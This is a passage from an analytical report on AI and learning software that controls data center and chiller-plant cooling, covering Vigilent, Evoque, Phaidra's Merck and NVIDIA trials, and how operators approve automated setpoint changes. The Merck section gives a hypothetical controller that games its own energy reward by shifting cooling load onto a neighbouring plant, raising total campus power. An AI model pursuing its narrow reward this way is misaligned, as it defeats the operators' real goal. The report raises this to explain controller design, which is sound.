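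The software then works out how each air handler affects each sensor. *Not Just for Google* (Branscombe, 2018) describes one way to do this, which is to switch a unit on or off briefly and record which temperatures change. The results form an "influence map", a floor plan that shows how much one unit cools or warms each spot. In one Sacramento office building, for example, turning on one air handler cooled an area with very few racks and raised the temperature where most of the racks stood. A wall and a lack of perforated floor tiles kept the unit's air from reaching those racks. Federspiel told Branscombe that a technician can hear such a unit running, feel the cold air and conclude that it works, although it does not help cool the servers.

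An invented example shows how the map helps. Three identical units serve two racks, and the air entering the racks must stay at or below 80°F:

| | Rack 1 | Rack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature with all units on | 74°F | 76°F |
| Effect of switching off unit A | +5°F | +1°F |
| Effect of switching off unit B | +1°F | +6°F |
| Effect of switching off unit C | −1°F | +2°F |

Switching off B would raise rack 2 to 82°F, so B has to stay on. If the effects add up, switching off both A and C gives 78°F at rack 1 and 79°F at rack 2, and B can do the work of all three units. Three separate thermostats could not reveal this, because each measures only its own return air.

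A Vigilent patent sets out a general version of the method. Varadi, Chin and colleagues (2018), in *Influence learning for managing physical conditions of an environmentally controlled space*, describe software that looks for the settings u that minimize a cost, such as total power, while every predicted temperature stays within its limit:

minimize J(u), subject to Tᵢ(u) ≤ Tmax for every sensor i

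The predictions Tᵢ(u) come from the influence model, which becomes outdated when somebody moves equipment and contains little information about a unit that has run at the same speed for weeks. The software therefore has a second mode for updating the model. It picks one unit, for instance one whose setting has hardly changed for longer than a set time, and runs it through a fixed sequence of settings. The other units adjust meanwhile to keep the room within its limits, and the test can end early if any sensor gets too warm. The software then compares the predicted temperatures with the measured ones and corrects the model by least squares, choosing the parameters that give the smallest total squared error.

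BCOOLER's exploration served the same purpose, but it varied all the settings at once. The patented method adjusts one machine at a time and can choose the one the model has the least information about. This is probably easier with air handlers than with chillers, because in a room with dozens of air handlers, nearby units can compensate for the one being tested.

Once the model is good enough, the software can save energy by slowing the fans, raising the temperature setpoints or switching units off. Which of these it uses depends a good deal on the installed hardware, as the early tests show.

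### Early tests in California

Public money helped pay for the first tests, so their methods and failures are unusually easy to inspect. At the Franchise Tax Board in 2009, Bell and Federspiel introduced one improvement at a time and took measurements for about two weeks after most of them. The control software kept five to seven of the 12 air handlers off at any given time. Fan power fell by 29.9 kW, or about 60%, from its initial level. The average cold-aisle temperature rose from 68.4°F to 72.5°F, but the highest reading was 3.3°F lower than before the project.

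The project also tested plastic curtains to keep hot air out of the cold aisles. They cost $58,193, slightly more than the control system, and saved an estimated $1,440 a year, compared with $30,564 for the control system. At first the curtains made things worse because hot air leaked forward through empty slots in the racks, and the software ran more air handlers to compensate until staff covered the gaps.

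Vigilent then installed its system at eight California state data centers, where every fan had been running constantly at full speed. Federspiel and Evers put the savings at 41% of cooling energy overall, and between 19% and 78% at individual sites. At seven of the sites, contractors fitted variable-speed drives, which let a fan run slower, and average fan speeds there fell to between 40% and 56%. The biggest site did not get drives because its air handlers were about to be replaced. The software could only switch those air handlers on and off, and it turned off seven of the 23 within a day.

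The fan savings are believable. Total fan power fell from 371 kW to 166 kW, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the energy Vigilent said it saved. The remaining savings are less reliable because the company estimated the heat each air handler removed from fan speed, rated airflow and air temperatures, then assumed how much power the chiller plant used to remove that heat. At the site with the 78% saving, the servers drew 176 kW after the installation, which takes about 50 tons of cooling, but Vigilent estimated that the air handlers provided only 18 tons. According to the paper, some heat can leave through the walls and floor slab, but almost two-thirds of it seems too much. Most of the baselines also covered only a day or two.

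The project aimed to save 4.7 million kWh a year but saved 2.3 million, partly because it covered fewer sites than planned and partly because people were reluctant to let the rooms warm up. After the installation, the average temperature at the tops of the racks was 70.6°F, ten degrees below the recommended upper limit, because site policies called for cool setpoints. In the largest data center, another agency controlled a cage of critical equipment and insisted on keeping its floor tiles as they were, so that area stayed overcooled.

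*Demonstration of Intelligent Control and Fan Improvements in Computer Room Air Handlers* (Coles, Greenberg and Vita, 2012) describes a third test, carried out in 2012, with a tighter comparison. It measured 72 air handlers in Digital Realty's commercial data center near Los Angeles. The fans ran without the control system for two hours in the morning and with it for two hours in the afternoon. Their power fell 37%, from 233 kW to 147 kW. Two of the authors worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the third at Vigilent. Two hours is a very short test, but the server load hardly changed over the day, and fan power does not depend on the season the way chiller power does.

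The saving varied widely between rooms. It was 4% in one, because the fans were already near full speed and the air was close to its limit, and about 75% in another. The control system saved 2.5% for the whole site, including the power the chiller plant no longer needed to remove the fans' heat. Digital Realty had already cut fan power by 47% by replacing the fans.

The control at Digital Realty was also very simple. All the fans in a room, or in rooms that shared an underfloor space, sped up or slowed down together until the hottest sensor was just within its limit. This method needs good sensors and variable-speed fans, but hardly needs an influence map. A fair part of what Vigilent's customers saved, there and at the state's data centers, probably came from finally measuring the right temperature. Learning matters more when the software has to decide which units to switch off, as it did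 at the Franchise Tax Board and, ten years later, near Chicago.

### The Evoque data center

Evoque bought AT&T's data centers in 2019 and found many of them old and overcooled. One was a 5 MW, 100,000-square-foot building in the Chicago area. John Diamond, an Evoque vice president, described it at an industry conference, as Yao (2022) reports in *Using AI to Cool Data Centers Yields Big Cost Savings*. The contractor BGIS had inspected the site and found 112 of its 121 air handlers running at 50% fan speed, with the fans drawing a total of 430 kW. BGIS also considered the 48°F chilled water temperature unfavorable, and it recommended Vigilent.

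Evoque installed the system and monitored the results for three months. The number of air handlers running fell to 65, and fan power fell by 30% to 300 kW. Diamond said that the site now needed only one of its six chillers, that its PUE had fallen by 20% and the carbon emissions from its cooling by 23%, and that it was saving almost $194,000 a year.

Those figures imply a good deal about the airflow. Each running unit used 3.8 kW before and 4.6 kW afterwards, about 20% more. Under the cube law that links a fan's power to its speed, the remaining fans must have sped up by about 6%, from 50% of full speed to 53%. Airflow rises in simple proportion to speed. The total airflow therefore fell to

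(65 × 53) / (112 × 50) ≈ 0.62

of what it had been, a drop of 38%.

This makes the choice of 65 units look odd. If the room needed only 62% of the air, the software could have left all 112 units on and slowed them to 62% of their previous speed. By the cube law, they would then have used 0.62³ × 430, or about 100 kW, a third of what the 65 units used.

One possible explanation is that real fans don't follow the cube law all the way down. Motors, belts and drives lose some power at any speed. When Vigilent agreed on a method of measuring savings with Sacramento's electric utility, the formula that Federspiel and Evers give had a term for this:

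P = P₁₀₀ × (F₀ + (1 − F₀) × S³)

P₁₀₀ is the power at full speed, S is the speed as a fraction of full speed, and F₀ is the share of full power that the fan loses regardless of speed. Applying the formula to Evoque's numbers, with different values of F₀, changes the answer completely:

| Fixed loss F₀ | Implied full-speed power per unit | Drop in airflow | Power if all 112 units had slowed down instead |
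|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31 kW | 38% | 101 kW |
| 10% | 18 kW | 35% | 264 kW |
| 15% | 15 kW | 34% | 304 kW |
| 20% | 13 kW | 32% | 332 kW |

With a fixed loss of around 15%, slowing all the fans would have saved no more than switching 47 of them off, and with a larger loss it would have saved less. Losses of this size are plausible. At four of the California state sites, the fans averaged just under half speed, where the pure cube law predicts about 12% of full power, but they drew between 16% and 32%. That implies an F₀ of 4% to 22%, though a few fans running faster than the average could account for some of the extra power. The second column also suggests a fixed loss, because a pure cube law would mean that Evoque's units each drew 31 kW at full speed, while the old fans at Digital Realty drew less than 10 kW per unit.

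The software may also have turned units off because fans often have a minimum speed. At the Franchise Tax Board it was normally 36 Hz on a 60 Hz supply, or 60% of full speed. Evoque's fans were already running below that, but slowing all 112 instead would have taken them to about 31%. The influence map may also have shown that some units did little to cool the racks, in which case turning them off lost no useful cooling. Turning units off also reduces wear on their belts and bearings.

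The $194,000 saving is harder to reconcile with the 130 kW reduction. Over a year, 130 kW comes to 1.14 million kWh, so the electricity would have to cost 17 cents per kWh, a high price for a big industrial customer. But the fans were probably not the only saving. BGIS's *Utilizing Innovative IoT and AI to drive efficient data centers* reports a 200 kW saving from its work with Evoque, with the same 20% cut in PUE. The paper does not name the site, but if it was the one near Chicago, the price comes down to 11 cents. At Digital Realty, cutting fan power by 86 kW reduced the heat from the fans enough to save an estimated 11 kW at the chiller plant. The same effect at Evoque would explain only about 17 kW of the extra 70 kW, and the rest would have to come from running the chiller plant differently.

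The PUE figure depends on some unlikely assumptions. With a steady server load, a 20% lower PUE means that the whole site uses 20% less electricity. If that 20% was 200 kW, the site had been using 1 MW, and the fans had been taking 43% of it. An old, mostly empty building might come close to that share. Diamond may also have meant a 20% cut in the overhead, which is a smaller saving. These are a customer's round numbers from a conference talk, and they do not show how the weather or the servers' load changed over the three months.

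Diamond said that the staff doubted the AI at first but accepted it once it delivered results. He called relying on it "a little bit of a leap of faith." This is their manager's account, not their own. Vigilent described similar resistance in a conference abstract published by IoT Practitioner, which said that operators feel it before they "let go of their imagined steering wheel."

Evoque later used the system elsewhere, which is better evidence of satisfaction than the talk. When a reporter visited the company's Virginia site for DCD's *The many lives of Evoque's data centers*, the installation across all its data centers was nearly finished. Drew Leonard, its vice president of strategy, said that some of them were running up to two-thirds fewer cooling units. He said that if one rack got too warm, the software might turn on a unit in a far corner because it had learned that this unit had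 more effect on the airflow at the rack.

### Other customers

Evoque was a late customer. By 2011 Verizon was using Vigilent at 24 data centers and saving 55 million kWh a year, according to the company, which works out at an average of about 260 kW per site. NTT, the Japanese telecommunications group, tried the software in San Jose, where it turned off nine of 14 air-conditioning units within two days. NTT later reported through Vigilent that its cooling costs had fallen by 32%. Branscombe, also citing Vigilent, gives a total of more than 600 data centers in 2018.

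In 2018, Rhonda Ascierto of the Uptime Institute told Branscombe that this kind of software pays off best in inefficient, middle-aged data centers with mechanical cooling. She estimated that 15% to 25% of the market might already be using software that adjusts cooling units automatically. At the time, people were still treating Google's project as the start of the field.

The data center company vXchnge tested Vigilent's software in a six-month pilot in Chappaqua, New York. It chose that site because the cooling units came from several manufacturers, which is more likely in older buildings. According to Mission Critical Magazine, the software turned the units on and off and changed their fan speeds, and it could switch on extra cooling if something failed or a temperature went too high. vXchnge then installed the software at two more sites.

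### Siemens and Schneider Electric as resellers

Many users of Vigilent's software bought it through another company. In 2018 Branscombe listed Siemens, Schneider Electric and Hitachi Vantara as companies that built it into their own data center systems.

The Siemens arrangement still holds. Siemens calls the product White Space Cooling Optimization ("white space" is the trade's term for the floor where the servers stand). Siemens' *White Space Cooling Optimization (WSCO) is powered by Vigilent* now reports more than 1,000 Vigilent deployments in 27 countries, including telephone exchanges and other buildings. Siemens advertises that the product will "autonomously optimize cooling operations."

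Siemens had its own software for the chiller plant, called Demand Flow, and wanted software for the air handlers to go with it. In ACHR News' *Siemens and Vigilent to Offer Data Center Thermal Optimization Solution*, Siemens argued that Demand Flow and Vigilent's software would save more together than separately. It published one example, from a financial company's data center. Siemens' *Increasing Data Center Performance through Optimization* (2018) reports a 37% saving at the chiller plant, which rose to 42% after Vigilent's software took over the air handlers. The power used by the 72 air handlers fell 71%, from 241.7 kW to 69.1 kW. They had been running all the time and now ran 20–30% of the time, so switching them off could account for nearly all of that cut.

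Zhan and colleagues had to check whether savings at the air handlers just move work to the chiller plant. Here the plant's energy use fell further, as the rise from 37% to 42% shows. Siemens attributes this to less pumping, and it also found that the plant could supply warmer water and keep its chillers off for longer in cool weather. Siemens was selling both products and chose which customer to write about.

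Vigilent's software was part of Schneider's EcoStruxure data center service in 2018. Schneider had earlier launched its Cooling Optimize module, which could respond automatically to hot spots and wasted cooling. *Schneider Launches New Cooling Intelligence for its Data Centre Infrastructure Management Software*, the announcement in Canadian Electrical Wholesaler, does not mention Vigilent. Neither does the coverage of Schneider's newest platform, EcoStruxure Foresight Operation. The partnership may have ended, or Schneider may no longer advertise it.

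### What the manufacturers offer now

Schneider's Foresight Operation is a much broader product than Vigilent's. It brings a site's electrical equipment and building systems together in one place, and Schneider planned to release it widely from the third quarter of 2026. According to Facilities Dive, Schneider claims that it will reduce engineers' workload by up to 40% and help them resolve faults involving both electrical and mechanical equipment 90% faster. Those are benefits of a system that advises engineers, but Schneider also describes it as a platform for control. The company has not made clear whether the software will change cooling setpoints without someone's approval.

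Siemens offers a second Vigilent product that also takes control actions, this one for ordinary buildings. Dynamic VAV Optimization works with variable air volume systems, which adjust the amount of air each zone of a building gets. Siemens says the software connects to the building's existing automation system, works out a comfortable range for each zone and acts to keep the zone within it.

Trane, which helped DeepMind run its live tests, has since bought BrainBox AI, a Montreal company whose software forecasts conditions in a commercial building and automatically sends new settings to the heating and cooling equipment. Honeywell's Forge Energy Optimization, a cloud service launched in 2019, similarly adjusts a building's setpoints in closed loop. Both products are mainly for offices, shops and other places where the goal is to keep people comfortable. An office that is a degree too warm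 gets complaints, whereas a data center company has contracts that depend on temperature.

Johnson Controls has the most ambitious plant of the group, though its software relies less on machine learning. Stanford University's central energy plant, which opened in 2015, heats and cools the campus. Stanford's engineers developed an optimizer that Johnson Controls licensed and turned into a product. The plant stores hot and cold water in large tanks, so it doesn't have to produce cooling just when the buildings need it. The optimizer uses forecasts of weather, demand and electricity prices to plan which machines should run and when to fill the tanks, and it can send the plan to the equipment. This is model-predictive control over a long horizon. BCOOLER's 15-minute horizon was too short to plan chilling water at night for the following afternoon.

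According to their makers, most of these products control cooling equipment directly. Manufacturers' brochures are poor evidence of whether customers leave the products in that mode.

### Getting permission to write a setpoint

The manufacturers have an advantage over companies like Vigilent and Phaidra, regardless of whose algorithms are better, because they make the BMS. An AI controller has to be able to change setpoints, and in most buildings these are set through the BMS. An outside company needs a connection to the BMS, a list of which address corresponds to which setting on which machine, the owner's permission to write to those addresses, and often the cooperation of whoever maintains the system. It also needs a rule for what happens when the existing sequence of operations writes a different value to the same address. BACnet, the most common protocol for building controls, has 16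 priority levels for settling such conflicts, and somebody has to decide which level the AI controller gets.

In Vigilent's early projects, how the software controlled the cooling depended largely on the equipment already there. The air handlers at the Franchise Tax Board had digital controllers connected to a BACnet gateway, through which the software could reset their setpoints and switch them on and off. The state's largest data center had no variable-speed drives, so Vigilent put switches on the air handlers. At these eight sites it also installed its own wireless network for the sensors and commands. Federspiel and Evers point out that the system could therefore work without using the data center's network, which removes one of the permissions an owner might refuse, but this approach requires a lot of extra hardware.

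That approach suits air handlers, which are separate boxes with one fan control each. It would be much harder in a chiller plant, where dozens of valves, pumps and machines already depend on the BMS to start in the right order. For this reason, BCOOLER controlled the plant through the BMS, and the link needed several revisions even with Trane as a partner.

The company that supplied the BMS already has the connection, the list of addresses and usually a maintenance contract. Tridium, whose Niagara software underlies many building control systems, describes a 36 MW data center where Niagara-based Honeywell controllers connect the chillers, the air-handling equipment and the electrical power management system. If the owner wanted learning software there, Honeywell could add it as an extension of the system it had installed, while an outsider would first have to ask for access. The BMS supplier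 would also be the first to know when someone changes the control program, which can spoil a learned model.

The manufacturers have access, but they have still relied on other companies for machine learning. Siemens sells Vigilent's software, and Trane worked with DeepMind and then bought BrainBox AI. Acquiring machine learning seems to have been easier for them than gaining access has been for the specialists. The makers of cooling units have instead put the software inside the machine. Vertiv, for example, sells a control that uses machine learning to adjust a cooling system's compressors, fans and condensers together, and told Branscombe that it makes the system up to 15% more efficient.

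The manufacturers' advantage is weakest in a building like the one in Chappaqua, which has several brands of equipment from different decades. No single manufacturer controls all of it, and an owner may prefer a supplier that doesn't sell its own equipment.

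## Phaidra's plants, from Merck to liquid-cooled AI servers

Phaidra doesn't make building controls, so its software has to work through systems that other companies installed. Sacra's *Phaidra*, a company profile, says that the software connects to them through standard protocols and needs no new hardware. Gao told Sequoia Capital that a cloud service reads about 10,000 streams of plant data every minute and sends back decisions, such as which pumps to run and how fast. The BMS or the machines' own controllers then carry out those decisions.

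Phaidra's *AI agents built for AI factory optimization* lists the settings that its software controls in chiller plants, including the number of chillers running, the temperature of the water they produce and the pressure difference in the chilled-water loop. BCOOLER sent the same kinds of settings to the BMS, although fixed rules determined how many chillers ran. BCOOLER's networks made more useful predictions from fewer measurements, so Phaidra's models may well ignore most of the 10,000 streams when predicting energy use.

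Much of the work comes before the software controls anything. The customer has to store the plant's data and make it available in real time, and somebody has to clean it. Gao said he could name a hundred ways a cooling plant's data can break. Phaidra also has to define limits the software can't cross. Gao tells customers that nobody knows in advance how much they will save, because if Phaidra could list what a plant was doing wrong, the plant wouldn't need AI. A controller might start by saving 1%, 5% or 10%, he said, and improve from there.

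### The trial at Merck

The drug company Merck was one of Phaidra's first customers. Its campus at West Point, Pennsylvania, makes vaccines and other medicines in 7 million square feet of buildings. Cooling uses almost 20% of the site's energy. Four chiller plants feed a single chilled-water loop and can together deliver 60,000 tons of cooling, 60 times as much as the chiller in Schwedler's example.

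According to Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024), the companies began talks in mid-2020. They picked West Point because Merck had just spent several years making it more efficient and had recently improved its sequence of operations, so any further savings would have to come from better control.

The first test ran for a month in the spring of 2021 at one of the four plants, in advisory mode. The software recommended setpoints, and the staff reviewed them and entered the ones they accepted. When they rejected a recommendation, they explained why, and Phaidra used their reasons to improve the controller's model of the plant. Phaidra reports three results, compared with the sequence of operations:

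| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Energy use | 16.2% lower |
| Thermal stability | 70.5% better |
| Excess equipment run time | 50.9% lower |

Phaidra doesn't define the second measure, but it is probably how often the water temperature left its permitted range. Before the trial, this happened less than 3% of the time, or under 43 minutes a day. A 70.5% reduction would cut that to under 13 minutes. Keeping the water within range may matter more to a vaccine factory than saving energy.

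Excess run time presumably means hours when a machine runs but the plant doesn't need it. Google's controller instead saved energy by spreading the load over more machines. Either approach can save energy, because the best number of machines depends on the load.

If all four plants had saved 16.2%, the whole site would have used about 3% less energy. One month of results from one plant isn't enough to establish that, and the season may have increased that plant's savings, since BCOOLER saved more in cool weather.

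### Four controllers on one water loop

Merck immediately approved closed-loop control for all four plants. Phaidra and Merck then spent nearly a year building a separate controller for each one, and all four were ready in April 2022. By the end of the year, the controllers had run the plants an average of 84% of the time. For the other 16%, about 27 hours a week, the plants ran under local control and missed any savings the AI would have made.

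Energy use fell and temperatures became steadier. Phaidra gives no figure for these gains but acknowledges that they were smaller than in the trial. Merck and Phaidra concluded that the controllers were falling short because each managed only its own plant, although the plants were connected.

A little algebra shows what was missing. Let q₁ to q₄ be the tons of cooling that each plant delivers, P₁ to P₄ the power each needs to do so, and Q the cooling that the campus needs. The campus as a whole should

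minimize P₁(q₁) + P₂(q₂) + P₃(q₃) + P₄(q₄), subject to q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ = Q

A good controller at the first plant can find how to deliver q₁ using the least power, but it can't determine whether q₁ is the right amount, because that depends on the other three plants. At the best split, one more ton of cooling takes the same extra power at every plant with spare capacity. Otherwise, the campus could save power by moving some of the load.

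Separate controllers can even move load in the wrong direction. Suppose that one more ton costs 0.5 kW at plant A and 0.7 kW at plant B, and that A's controller earns its reward for cutting A's own energy use. If it slows A's pumps, less of the campus's water passes through A and more passes through B. Suppose 1,000 tons of load move this way:

| | Change in power |
|---|---|
| Plant A | −500 kW |
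| Plant B | +700 kW |
| Campus | +200 kW |

A's controller would learn to slow the pumps, and no constraint would stop it because B would keep the buildings cold. Scoring each controller on power per ton of cooling would remove this particular incentive, but still no one would be choosing how to divide the cooling load between A and B.

Water temperature creates a similar problem. If A sends out water at 42°F and B sends out the same amount at 46°F, the buildings get a mixture at 44°F. B's controller could learn that 46°F is acceptable, even though it is acceptable only because A's water is colder. If A then warms its water too, the mixture becomes too warm, and both controllers may lower their temperatures at the same time and overshoot. Each controller's training data also include the effects of the other three, so it can attribute a change to its own actions when a neighbor caused it.

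The shared loop may also have affected the trial. One plant followed AI recommendations while the other three followed fixed rules, so the first plant could have used less energy partly because the others supplied more of the cooling. Whether this inflated the 16.2% depends on whether Phaidra measured total energy or energy per ton of cooling. Once all four plants had AI controllers, such savings would have canceled out across the campus. Hot summer weather and the hours under local control could also explain why the later gains were smaller.

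Phaidra's solution was a fifth controller, the "AI Conductor", which went live in early 2023. It uses data from the whole campus to set how much chilled water each plant should make, and the four original controllers determine how to make it. In the notation above, the conductor sets q₁ to q₄ and each plant's controller minimizes its own P. Phaidra reports that the trends have continued to improve, even as the equipment ages, but gives no percentage. The best-known figure from Merck, 16%, still comes from the month when people entered the settings by hand at a single plant, as Gao made clear when he gave the figure to Sequoia Capital.

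### The Singapore pilot

In August 2024, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC), a large data center company based in Singapore, announced the first pilot of Phaidra's controllers in Asia. According to STT GDC's *ST Telemedia Global Data Centres Collaborates with Phaidra* (2024), the pilot buildings cool some servers with air and others with liquid, which is harder to manage than air cooling alone. The company estimated that the pilot would save 10% of cooling energy at first and expected up to 30% as the controller learned from more data, though Gao says nobody can make this kind of forecast. Google had reported a similar rise in savings, from 12% to around 30%.

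Saving 10% of the cooling energy would cut a data center's total energy use by only about 2%, and saving 30% would cut it by about 6%. These estimates use STT GDC's average PUE of 1.44 in 2025 and Phaidra's estimate that cooling typically makes up about 70% of a data center's overhead.

STT GDC has reported on its energy use since then without giving a result for the pilot. STT GDC's *Our Progress* counts the pilot among the company's achievements of 2024. STT GDC's *Scaling with Responsibility* (2026), which covers 2025, lists it as a milestone from the year before and credits the savings in Singapore to other work:

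- Variable-speed drives on the condenser-water pumps improved the efficiency of the water side by 5%.
- New temperature setpoints at three data centers let the fans run slower, which improved the efficiency of the air side by 25%, 13% and 5%.
- More efficient chillers cut chiller energy by 39%.

An AI controller could have found the new temperature setpoints, but STT GDC doesn't connect them with the pilot. The contract may keep the pilot's results private, but STT GDC published a 5% gain from pump drives and would have had good reason to publish a 10% gain from AI. The most likely explanations are that the pilot saved less than STT GDC hoped or that it hasn't finished.

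### Why liquid-cooled servers need a faster response

Phaidra has since moved toward data centers built for AI, which it calls "AI factories". According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, their racks give off more than 135 kW of heat each, compared with 20 kW for ordinary racks. Air can't easily carry that much heat away, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps the coolant around a closed loop and passes its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger.

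The heat also arrives suddenly. Training a large AI model uses thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation, and they work in sync. Phaidra (2026) notes that a cluster can jump from idle to full power within seconds when a job starts.

The effect on the coolant follows from a simple heat balance. If P is the rack's heat in kilowatts, m the coolant flow in kilograms per second and c the heat needed to warm a kilogram of coolant by 1°C, then the coolant's temperature gain on its way through the rack is

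ΔT = P / (m × c)

For water, c is about 4.19 kJ, and a liter weighs about a kilogram. At a flow of 2 liters per second, a 60 kW rack warms the water by 60 / (2 × 4.19), or about 7°C. If the rack's power rises to 130 kW and the flow stays the same, the water warms by about 16°C and returns to the CDU about 8°C warmer than before. Unless the CDU removes more heat, the water also goes back to the chips warmer.

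The pump would have to raise the flow to 4.3 liters per second to bring the gain back to 7°C. A pump's power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so this would take about ten times the pumping power. The CDU can also let more of the building's cold water through the heat exchanger, which makes the coolant colder before it reaches the rack.

Both responses depend on timing. The usual controller in a CDU is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which calculates its command u from the error e, the difference between the measured temperature and the setpoint:

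u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The first term responds to the size of the error, the second to how long it has lasted and the third to how fast it is growing. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ set the strength of each response, and engineers tune them for the site. When the coolant is steady at the setpoint, none of the terms changes until the coolant's temperature does, not even the third, which responds earliest.

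According to Phaidra, the resulting delay is three to five minutes because coolant changes temperature slowly. In that time, the GPUs can get hot enough to slow themselves down for protection. To avoid this, data center companies keep the coolant colder than the chips need, which uses more energy.

### Reading the racks' power

Phaidra's controller uses *feed-forward control*, measuring the cause of a disturbance and acting before the effect appears. It reads the racks' power draw in real time. Since nearly all of that power becomes heat, a jump in power shows how much more heat is about to enter the coolant. The controller then sends new setpoints to the CDU, which adjusts its own equipment to meet them. This is the same arrangement as in a chiller plant.

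In the example, the rack's extra 70 kW produces 4.7 kWh of heat over four minutes but only 0.2 kWh over 10 seconds, so a cooling system that responds early has much less accumulated heat to remove.

The same idea can help with chillers. Uptime Institute describes AI systems that forecast demand from computing schedules and live data, then start chillers or adjust flows before the load arrives. Phaidra now offers a separate controller for this. According to Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure*, it starts and stops chillers to absorb sudden rises in the whole building's load while keeping PUE low.

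### Tests with NVIDIA and CoreWeave

Phaidra first trained its CDU controller in a simulator. Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) describes how the company worked with NVIDIA's data center engineers on a digital twin, or detailed simulation, of a particular DGX SuperPOD, a large AI cluster that NVIDIA sells as a complete system. The team tried several controller designs in the simulation, trained the best one further on simulated data, and then connected it to NVIDIA GB200 systems running real AI jobs.

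The live test compared the existing control system, which experts had already tuned, with the AI controller as it came out of the simulator and the same controller after several hours of learning on the live system. Each was tested during load ramps of 30–70%. The AI controller reduced the temperature spikes as soon as it was switched on and reduced them further after the live learning. Phaidra says simulation cut development from several quarters to weeks.

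In March 2026 Phaidra announced results from further tests with NVIDIA and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI. Another partner, the data center developer Applied Digital, which runs large campuses, helped write the white paper on the method. The companies ran A/B tests, which compare two controllers under similar conditions, on a SuperPOD that was training language models and on CoreWeave's GB200 racks. Phaidra reports that during sudden load ramps, the AI controller reduced how far the temperature rose past its target by 75–80% compared with PID controllers that the company describes as optimally tuned. It also reports that the response time fell from minutes to less than 10 seconds.

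Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* reports the same result in degrees, with temperature spikes falling from 5–6°C to about 1°C. *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026), also from Phaidra, reports a proportionally larger reduction at a 100 MW cluster, from 3–5°C to less than 0.5°C.

A large reduction is physically plausible for a controller that acts minutes earlier, but it is less clear how much of the reduction required AI. Unlike the old controller, the new one could read the racks' power and could learn. A fixed formula based on the heat balance could also read the power and adjust the CDU early. To isolate the value of learning, the companies would have to compare Phaidra's controller with a well-tuned formula of that kind. The controller improved after several hours on the live system, which suggests that learning contributed something. For example, the controller could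 learn how quickly a particular CDU responds, which no general formula would include.

The companies behind the tests also had an interest in the outcome. NVIDIA sells the chips that the controller protects, and Sacra lists it among the investors in Phaidra's $50 million funding round in October 2025.

Phaidra's success, like Meta's, is an exception to Zhan and colleagues' argument that controllers trained in simulation rarely work in practice. Conditions were favorable in both cases. The server maker helped with Phaidra's simulation. Chiller plants are nearly all different, but many data centers buy the same server racks, so the work on one simulator can be reused.

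### From steadier temperatures to energy savings

The headline results are about temperature. The energy saving is supposed to come afterwards, when a data center company uses the steadier temperature to run the coolant warmer. Suppose the coolant must never exceed 45°C, the temperature that NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* gives for its newest liquid-cooling designs. Cutting spikes from 6°C above the target to 1°C would then raise the highest possible target from 39°C to 44°C. Warmer coolant can transfer its heat to warmer building water, which needs less cooling from the chillers, or none.

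Phaidra describes this as the basis for the next phase of the collaboration, in which data center companies would use the power saved on cooling for servers. It estimates that warmer coolant could bring a one-gigawatt site billions of dollars in extra revenue a year. This projection assumes that the site can get more chips and sell the computing. On its home page, Phaidra advertises a 30% reduction in cooling costs and a 25% improvement in energy efficiency, both from "production environments", but it doesn't name the sites or say what it compared them with.

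After the tests, Phaidra and CoreWeave began extending the controllers to the rest of CoreWeave's liquid-cooled data centers. They have not announced results from this expansion. Phaidra's home page also names NVIDIA, Applied Digital, Aligned and AirTrunk among its customers, though they may not all let Phaidra control their cooling. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Aligned is deploying Prism, an assistant for operators that can read the plant's data but not change any settings.

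### What people can approve at this speed

Google's operators received new recommendations about every 15 minutes in 2016, and Merck's staff entered recommendations by hand for a month. Nobody could enter them by hand for a CDU controller that has to respond within 10 seconds. If an operator took one minute to read and accept a recommendation, the rack in the example would give off 1.2 kWh of extra heat in that time, six times as much as in 10 seconds. The recommendations would also arrive all at once, because the racks speed up together, and a 100 MW cluster has more than 700 racks at 130 kW each.

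People therefore have to approve the software's actions in advance. They can decide which CDUs it controls, how far it may move each setpoint and what should make it hand back control, then review its performance afterwards. This makes the list of constraints more important, and Luo and colleagues found that list slow to compile and easy to get wrong. An operator may have time to notice a missing limit in a chiller plant before it does any harm, but during a load ramp that lasts seconds, they would probably learn of it from the alarm.

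It also rules out a trial like Merck's, where staff could reject a recommendation and Phaidra could learn from their reasons. Simulation and A/B tests must replace it. Engineers could also log the controller's decisions without applying them, as *LC-Opt* proposes. They would be able to spot obviously bad decisions, but not see how the coolant would have responded.

An unnamed operator narrates Phaidra's post about the 100 MW cluster and says the AI handles coordination that happens too fast for people to manage alone. The post is marketing, but the arithmetic supports this claim.

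This is a smaller loss of human control than it might seem, since nobody approved each move of the PID controller either. In a chiller plant, AI takes over choices that operators used to make, while in a CDU it mostly supplements a device that was already automatic. But a PID controller with fixed constants will respond to the same temperatures in the same way next month. Phaidra's controller changed its behavior within hours of going live, so it may no longer respond as it did when engineers tested it. A data center company could turn off the learning after testing, but the controller could then no longer adapt to new workloads and aging hardware, which is part of what Phaidra is selling.

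## How control passes between the software and the operators

Because a chiller plant changes slowly, its owner can hand over control in stages. The software at first only monitors the plant, then recommends changes to settings, then makes those changes itself within narrow limits, and finally within wider ones.

Oil refineries and chemical plants went through similar stages with advanced process control, software that uses a model of the plant to keep it near its most profitable settings. According to The IT/OT Insider's *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, an article sponsored by a company that sells industrial AI, the stages took almost 30 years. In the 1970s, engineers ran simulations on mainframe computers that needed hours to suggest setpoints. By the late 1980s the suggestions came in near-real time, but most operators overrode them. In the 1990s the software began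 to change settings directly within narrow bounds, and it now runs around the clock on thousands of units. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* describes plants where operators still check the software's settings and apply them by hand.

Google's software went from advising operators to controlling the cooling plants directly within about two years. At Merck, staff entered the software's recommendations for only a month.

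### What each step can prove

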